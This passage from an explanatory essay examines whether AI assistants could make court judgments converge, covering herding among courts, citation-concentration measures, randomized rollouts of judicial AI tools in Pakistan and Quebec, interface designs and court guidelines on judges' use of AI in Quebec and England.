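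Each court in the example has good reason to follow the others, so herding doesn't require any judge to be lazy. Daughety and Reinganum illustrate it with a law whose basic provision six appeals courts had upheld before the Supreme Court struck it down. They warn that other wrong decisions reached by herding may go uncorrected, because the Court rarely reviews questions on which lower courts agree. In *Careerist Judges*, a related model, judges also consider how their rulings affect the chance of an appeal. A judge who worries about appeals would have a further reason to follow the majority if losing parties took a departure from it as a sign that they might win on appeal.

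Real courts follow one another less readily than these models predict. State courts disagreed about the economic loss rule for 35 years, although each could read what the others had decided. A judge can also see another court's reasoning, not just the result, and may find it unconvincing.

Still, herding changes the comparison with AI. In the simple version of the herding model, the herd settles on the right answer 84% of the time, so an assistant that is right 90% of the time would improve on it. An assistant could also break up a herd by giving each court a fresh analysis. But if it searched other courts' rulings and summarized them as the prevailing view, it could make herding worse by showing every court the majority position at once.

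Reviewers can usually see herding, because a court that follows other courts normally cites them. A supreme court can see that the ninth ruling relied on the first two and give it less weight. Reliance on an assistant can be harder to see, because the opinion cites the cases the assistant supplied and may look like independent research.

### AI as a source of corrections

Supporters of AI in courts can point out that many mistakes last because nobody has time to find them. An assistant could find neglected decisions, identify conflicts between courts and test a draft before the judge signs it.

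Few cases cite neglected decisions, so citations are a poor way to find them. An assistant that searches by the meaning of the text, without favoring heavily cited cases, could find a ruling from a small court that answers the losing side's question exactly. The Irish Wikipedia experiment suggests that judges would use such a ruling.

Software seems well suited to finding splits between courts. The Congressional Research Service counts a split only when a court acknowledges it in a controlling opinion, and only on topics of interest to Congress. The twelve regional courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in fiscal 2025, and some of these probably conflict in ways the courts did not acknowledge. Software that compared how each court answers the same question could flag these conflicts for lawyers, judges and members of Congress. It could also warn a panel about to create a split.

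Such a warning could do good or harm. It might lead a panel that stood alone to rethink a mistake, as the court below in *Tinklenberg* perhaps should have, but it might also make a panel back down when it was about to disagree with six other courts about an unconstitutional law. Detecting more splits also wouldn't give the Supreme Court more time to resolve them. *Which Splits?* reports that the Court takes fewer cases each year and increasingly leaves splits unresolved for longer. Flagging more splits would help mainly if the justices or Congress used the flags to choose the most important ones.

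The evidence on testing drafts is mixed. When Begin and colleagues had one agent review and revise its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on the questions about misconceptions, and by 12.4 points on difficult science questions. Ten agents that debated one another reached 74% accuracy, higher than ten that bet against one another. Giving ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. These were small models, and stronger ones may review their own work better. Still, the results suggest it is better to ask for an opposing view, preferably from a different model, than to ask the same assistant whether it is sure.

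Whether a judge decides before consulting the assistant also matters. Suppose a judge who is right 70% of the time reaches a decision alone, then consults an assistant that is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes. In 100 cases, they will disagree on 34, including 27 of the judge's 30 mistakes, and both will be wrong on three. A judge who reconsidered all 34 disagreements and settled each one correctly would be right 97% of the time, while one who always deferred to the assistant would be right 90% of the time.

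## How could convergence in court decisions be detected and prevented?

Researchers would have to compare judgments in bulk to detect convergence, because ten judges who all cite the same two cases may each be citing them correctly. In a comment under the Slaw column, reader Steph Swierenga proposed tracking the variety of cited authorities and the similarity of the text, and comparing both with judgments from before AI drafting. Published judgments already contain the necessary data.

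### A test that could start now

Researchers would first pick legal questions that courts decided often both before and after 2023, when AI assistants came into wide use. They would drop any question on which a higher court or legislature changed the law during that period, since judges would cite the new law whether or not they used AI. Most questions produce too few judgments to reveal a small shift on their own, so researchers would measure the change within each question and average the results over several hundred questions.

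To measure concentration, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the share of all citations that go to case *i*. The index is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + *s*<sub>3</sub>² + …

Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. *H* is 1 if every citation goes to one case and close to 0 if citations spread evenly over many. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equally cited cases that would produce the same *H*.

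Suppose ten judgments from 2019 and ten from 2025 decide the marina dispute, and each cites two cases.

| Case cited | Decided | Citations in 2019 | Citations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping case | 1978 | 5 | 10 |
| Contracts enforced as written | 1988 | 3 | 6 |
| Parking ticket case | 2008 | 4 | 2 |
| Gym case | 2015 | 4 | 2 |
| Four other cases, once each | 2004 | 4 | 0 |

For 2019, *H* = 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.175, equivalent to 5.7 equally popular cases. For 2025, *H* = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36, equivalent to 2.8.

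A higher *H* doesn't by itself show entrenchment, since judges could all have moved to the gym case, so it helps to check the age of the cited cases too. Their average age rises from 20.9 years to 37.3. If the 2025 judges had cited exactly what the 2019 judges cited, it would still have risen to 26.9, because those cases would be six years older. The other 10.4 years come from a shift towards older cases.

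The two periods also need equal numbers of citations. If the true index is 0.10, a random sample of 20 citations will give an index of 0.145 on average, and a sample of 200 will give 0.105. If judges only started citing more cases, their citations would look less concentrated.

Software can score how similar the wording and meaning of two judges' decisions on the same question are. Researchers should first remove quotations from statutes and earlier cases. They should measure meaning as well as shared phrases because editing can remove those phrases, as it did in the story-writing experiment. The score would still combine similarities in facts, law and writing conventions, so lawyers would have to read a sample of decisions and record the reasons judges gave.

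A court can also test an assistant before judges use it. For its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), the Superior Court of Québec ran ten test questions or texts through each of nine assistants and scored the quality of the answers. Asking each legal question twenty times in different words and calculating *H* for the recommended cases would show how narrow the recommendations are, but not whether judges follow them.

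### What else could change the numbers

Citation habits were changing long before AI. Disruption scores fell for two centuries, citation lists grew longer, and research moved online. Researchers should therefore compare recent data with the earlier trend, not the earlier average. If *H* was 0.150 in 2016 and rose by 0.002 a year, it would reach 0.168 in 2025 without AI, so a measured value of 0.174 would be only 0.006 above the trend. Comparing it with the 2016–2022 average of 0.156 would triple the apparent effect. Researchers can also repeat the analysis as if AI had arrived in 2018. If that also produces a jump, the method is picking up something other than AI.

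Unreported use is harder to deal with. According to the Superior Court of Québec, several of its judges were already using consumer AI tools before the pilot, and 12 of the 13 volunteers in its main opening survey had used AI at least rarely. Canadian Lawyer surveyed courts for *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, and only three said they had rules on how law clerks may use AI.

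Researchers can estimate how much of a large body of text was written by AI without classifying each document. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method based on word frequencies. Its estimates were off by 1.8% on text like its training data and 2.4% on other text, compared with 6.2% and 11.2% for the best method that classifies texts individually. It detected a rise in AI text after ChatGPT's release in peer reviews for machine-learning conferences, but not in reviews for *Nature*. Retrained on judgments, it could show whether decisions converge more in courts with more AI text. But it would miss judges who use an assistant to find cases and write the judgments themselves.

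AI may also influence judgments through lawyers' briefs, possibly in the opposite direction. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones and draw them from a "broader and less canonical set", which is evidence that models don't always favor famous cases. If judges adopt these citations, AI-assisted briefs could make judgments more varied while AI-assisted research in judges' chambers makes them more alike, and the overall index might not change.

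US federal courts make most briefs public, so researchers could separate the citations that a party supplied from those the court added, and calculate *H* for each group. Disclosure rules may not help much. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council in England has recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI. But witness statements and expert reports contain evidence rather than the legal arguments that cite precedent.

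### Giving judges access at different times

Random assignment can rule out the effects of other changes around 2023, which a before-and-after comparison cannot do. In the first wave of the Pakistan trial, Mehmood and colleagues randomly gave 487 judges access to JudgeGPT and a course on using it, and scheduled another 492 to receive both in September 2024. Until then, both groups were subject to the same statutes, higher-court rulings and long-run trends, so a difference between them could be attributed to the tool and the course.

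Convergence means that judges become more alike, so researchers would have to compare them in pairs. Suppose the average similarity between two judges with an AI tool rises from 0.40 to 0.46, while the similarity between two judges on the waiting list for it rises from 0.41 to 0.43. The estimated effect of the tool is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. If pairs with one judge from each group also become more alike, the tool is moving its users towards what other judges already do, but if they become less alike, the users are forming a separate group. Because each judge belongs to many pairs, the usual margins of error would be too narrow. Researchers can instead shuffle the group labels thousands of times and see how often chance alone produces an effect that large.

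A third group of judges using a rival assistant would show whether judges converge because they share a product. If judges with different assistants converge as much as judges with the same one, buying from several suppliers won't help prevent convergence.

AI use in the control group can hide AI's effect on convergence. In Pakistan, judges with targeted training were only about 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to use AI every week. If every AI tool had the same effect on convergence, comparing the two groups would show roughly an eighth of that effect.

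Quebec's pilot illustrates other practical problems. The court chose 22 judges from 42 volunteers and divided them into three groups. One group had access to the AI tools throughout, one lost it early and one received it late. The court modeled this design on a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups receive a treatment one after another until all have it. But it dropped its planned control group because supporting the participants took too much work, and judges quickly copied one another's uses of the tools at weekly meetings. The court measured use and satisfaction, not the content of judgments. In the final survey, no judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but judges can't detect convergence by looking only at their own work.

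The court also had to delay the launch by several weeks to retest its assistants when the model behind Microsoft Copilot changed from GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1. An update like this can change every user's answers at once, so researchers would need to record its date.

Two planned rollouts could provide better tests. Dozens more Chinese cities will introduce the AI system that Shenzhen's courts use, according to the South China Morning Post, and Scottish Legal News reports that the UK government plans to trial AI legal research assistants for Crown Court judges. Researchers could compare courts that have the tool with courts still waiting for it, ideally with a lottery deciding the order, since the courts that volunteer first may be unusual. Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and a heavier workload could also make judgments more formulaic.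 Crown Court judges publish few written rulings, so researchers would need unpublished ones.

### Deciding before consulting the tool

A judge who reaches a view before seeing the assistant's answer has something to compare it with. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can pull a person's thinking towards it. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentencing at least as much as precedent did.

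But deciding a case before consulting a model may protect only the outcome. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li observed judges in Shenzhen deciding cases and then asking a language model to justify the result. Liu and Li warn that judges easily overlook errors in arguments that support what they have already decided. The practice could also make judges' reasons more alike, since a model that wrote essays for different people who shared a main argument gave them much the same supporting points. To keep their reasons varied, judges would have to choose their grounds and authorities, as well as the result, before asking the model.

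The evidence that judges would converge less if they formed a view before seeing the assistant's answer is indirect. A trial could test this by having the assistant withhold its answer from half the judges until they type in a provisional view with reasons.

### Showing several answers

Nielsen and colleagues object to the chat window because it presents one answer from one model and hides that another run might produce a different one. They propose interfaces that run a question many times, save the results and show the answers side by side. Their main example is Kevin Newsom, the appeals judge who asked chatbots what "landscaping" covers. If a model picks one side 60% of the time, a single answer doesn't show the split, but nine answers would include some disagreement about 99% of the time. The saved results would also give researchers the record of AI use that they now lack.

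Showing several answers doesn't guarantee variety, though. In a later case, Newsom collected many answers to look for a "common core". If two judges each take one answer from the model that picks one side 60% of the time, they will agree 52% of the time. If each takes the majority of nine answers, they will agree 61% of the time. An interface that highlights the most common answer could therefore make judges more alike.

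Showing judges opposing lines of authority, with the best cases for each side, would probably preserve more variety. Two findings support this indirectly. Chinese law students imposed harsher sentences after reading a list of cases tilted that way, so the mix of cases shown can affect decisions, and models produce much more varied arguments when asked for a varied set. Nielsen and colleagues base their own argument on a close study of Newsom's two opinions. It is not yet known whether judges shown both sides would cite more varied cases.

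They also suggest that judges may turn to AI most in hard cases, where the judges are unsure and the models are more likely to fail. If so, interface design matters most on unsettled questions like the marina clause.

### Different models for trial and appeal courts

If appeals judges used a different AI assistant from trial judges, they might catch more of the mistakes made by the trial judges' assistant. No study seems to have tested this in courts, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the possible benefit.

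Suppose each court's assistant is right 90% of the time and every loser appeals. If the appeals panel just follows its own assistant, 10% of cases end wrongly, the same as when both courts share an assistant. The panel can do better by treating disagreement between the assistants as a warning. Suppose it accepts the result when they agree, and when they differ it works out the case for itself and is right 78% of the time. If the assistants' errors correlate at *r*, both are wrong in a share 0.01 + 0.09*r* of cases.

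| Correlation between the assistants' errors | Both wrong | Assistants disagree | Cases that end wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| 1 (same errors) | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Begin and colleagues found between different companies' models. That correlation may be too low for courts, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. The cases on which the assistants disagree are also probably harder than average, so the panel might get fewer than 78% of them right.

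A court would also have to know which model each product uses. Quebec's nine assistants had separate names and tasks, but all ran on Microsoft's Copilot platform.

### Training models to fail on different cases

Developers could also try to make it unlikely that all assistants get the same case wrong by training each one on a separate sample, as Cohen and colleagues describe in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. But three assistants would need three times as much data, and a legal system can't produce extra precedents on demand.

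Cohen and colleagues' alternative relies on a single body of data and a property called replicability. A training method is replicable if, with its random choices held fixed, it almost always produces the same model from different samples. The model depends mainly on the random choices and very little on which cases were in the sample, so developers can rerun the training with new random choices and get models whose mistakes are nearly independent. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a shared failure shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. They consider the method worthwhile only for developers who need replicability anyway.

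Rerunning doesn't help with a rare kind of case that is missing from the data, such as a dispute over a boat whose owner lives on it. If one dispute in 1,000 is of that kind, a random set of 1,000 disputes has a 37% chance of containing none. With 3,000 disputes the chance is 5%, and with 4,600 it is 1%. Every additional 2,300 disputes cuts the chance by another factor of ten.

These results are mathematical proofs about software that sorts cases into two categories with known right answers. AI legal assistants write text, are built on models trained on much the same public material, and are used on questions whose right answer lawyers dispute. This remedy is therefore the furthest from practical use in courts.

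### What Quebec and England require

Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts adopted common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI on 31 August 2026. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* presents them as recommendations, but some of the wording is stricter. One clause lists legal reasoning, assessing evidence, deciding the outcome and drafting any part of the reasons as "not recommended" uses of AI. The next says that judges must not use AI to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility or formulate reasons.

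The guidelines let judges consider using AI for a few supporting tasks, such as correcting the language of their own texts (but not draft judgments), building a chronology from facts the judge has identified, writing purely descriptive summaries, and finding information in a specific document. Open-ended searches for case law aren't on the list. An optional checklist covers whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using the tool's text as a starting point for the reasons, and kept a record of that analysis.

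The guidelines warn about cognitive anchoring as a risk to the individual judge but never mention uniformity between judges. Still, judges who followed them would avoid the uses most likely to cause convergence, which would then come mainly through lawyers' briefs. The courts wrote the guidelines for a period when they have no approved AI tool of their own, so they may loosen the limits when they get one.

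Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that earlier in 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside a labor arbitrator's decision because AI had helped write the reasons. The court was concerned, among other things, that the rigid logic of AI is inconsistent with the exercise of discretion.

The judiciary of England and Wales takes a more permissive approach. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, says that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". It is for the senior judges and officials who introduce AI tools, and complements separate guidance for individual judges. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes its requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output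 used in judicial work. Scottish Legal News adds that AI may not determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning.

The statement's declared aims are to support the administration of justice, safeguard judicial independence and maintain public confidence. Uniformity between judges does not appear in those aims or in the two press accounts of the statement's safeguards. Verification doesn't prevent such uniformity, because ten judges can each confirm that the same recommended case is real and relevant.

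Other safeguards could increase convergence. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. These security rules are sensible, but they reduce the number of products in use. An assistant with no web access and no case database must also rely on its training text for the law, and earlier models were more reliable on prominent cases than on obscure ones.

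A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use goes ahead. It could add a test of how many different authorities a tool recommends when judges ask the same question in different words.
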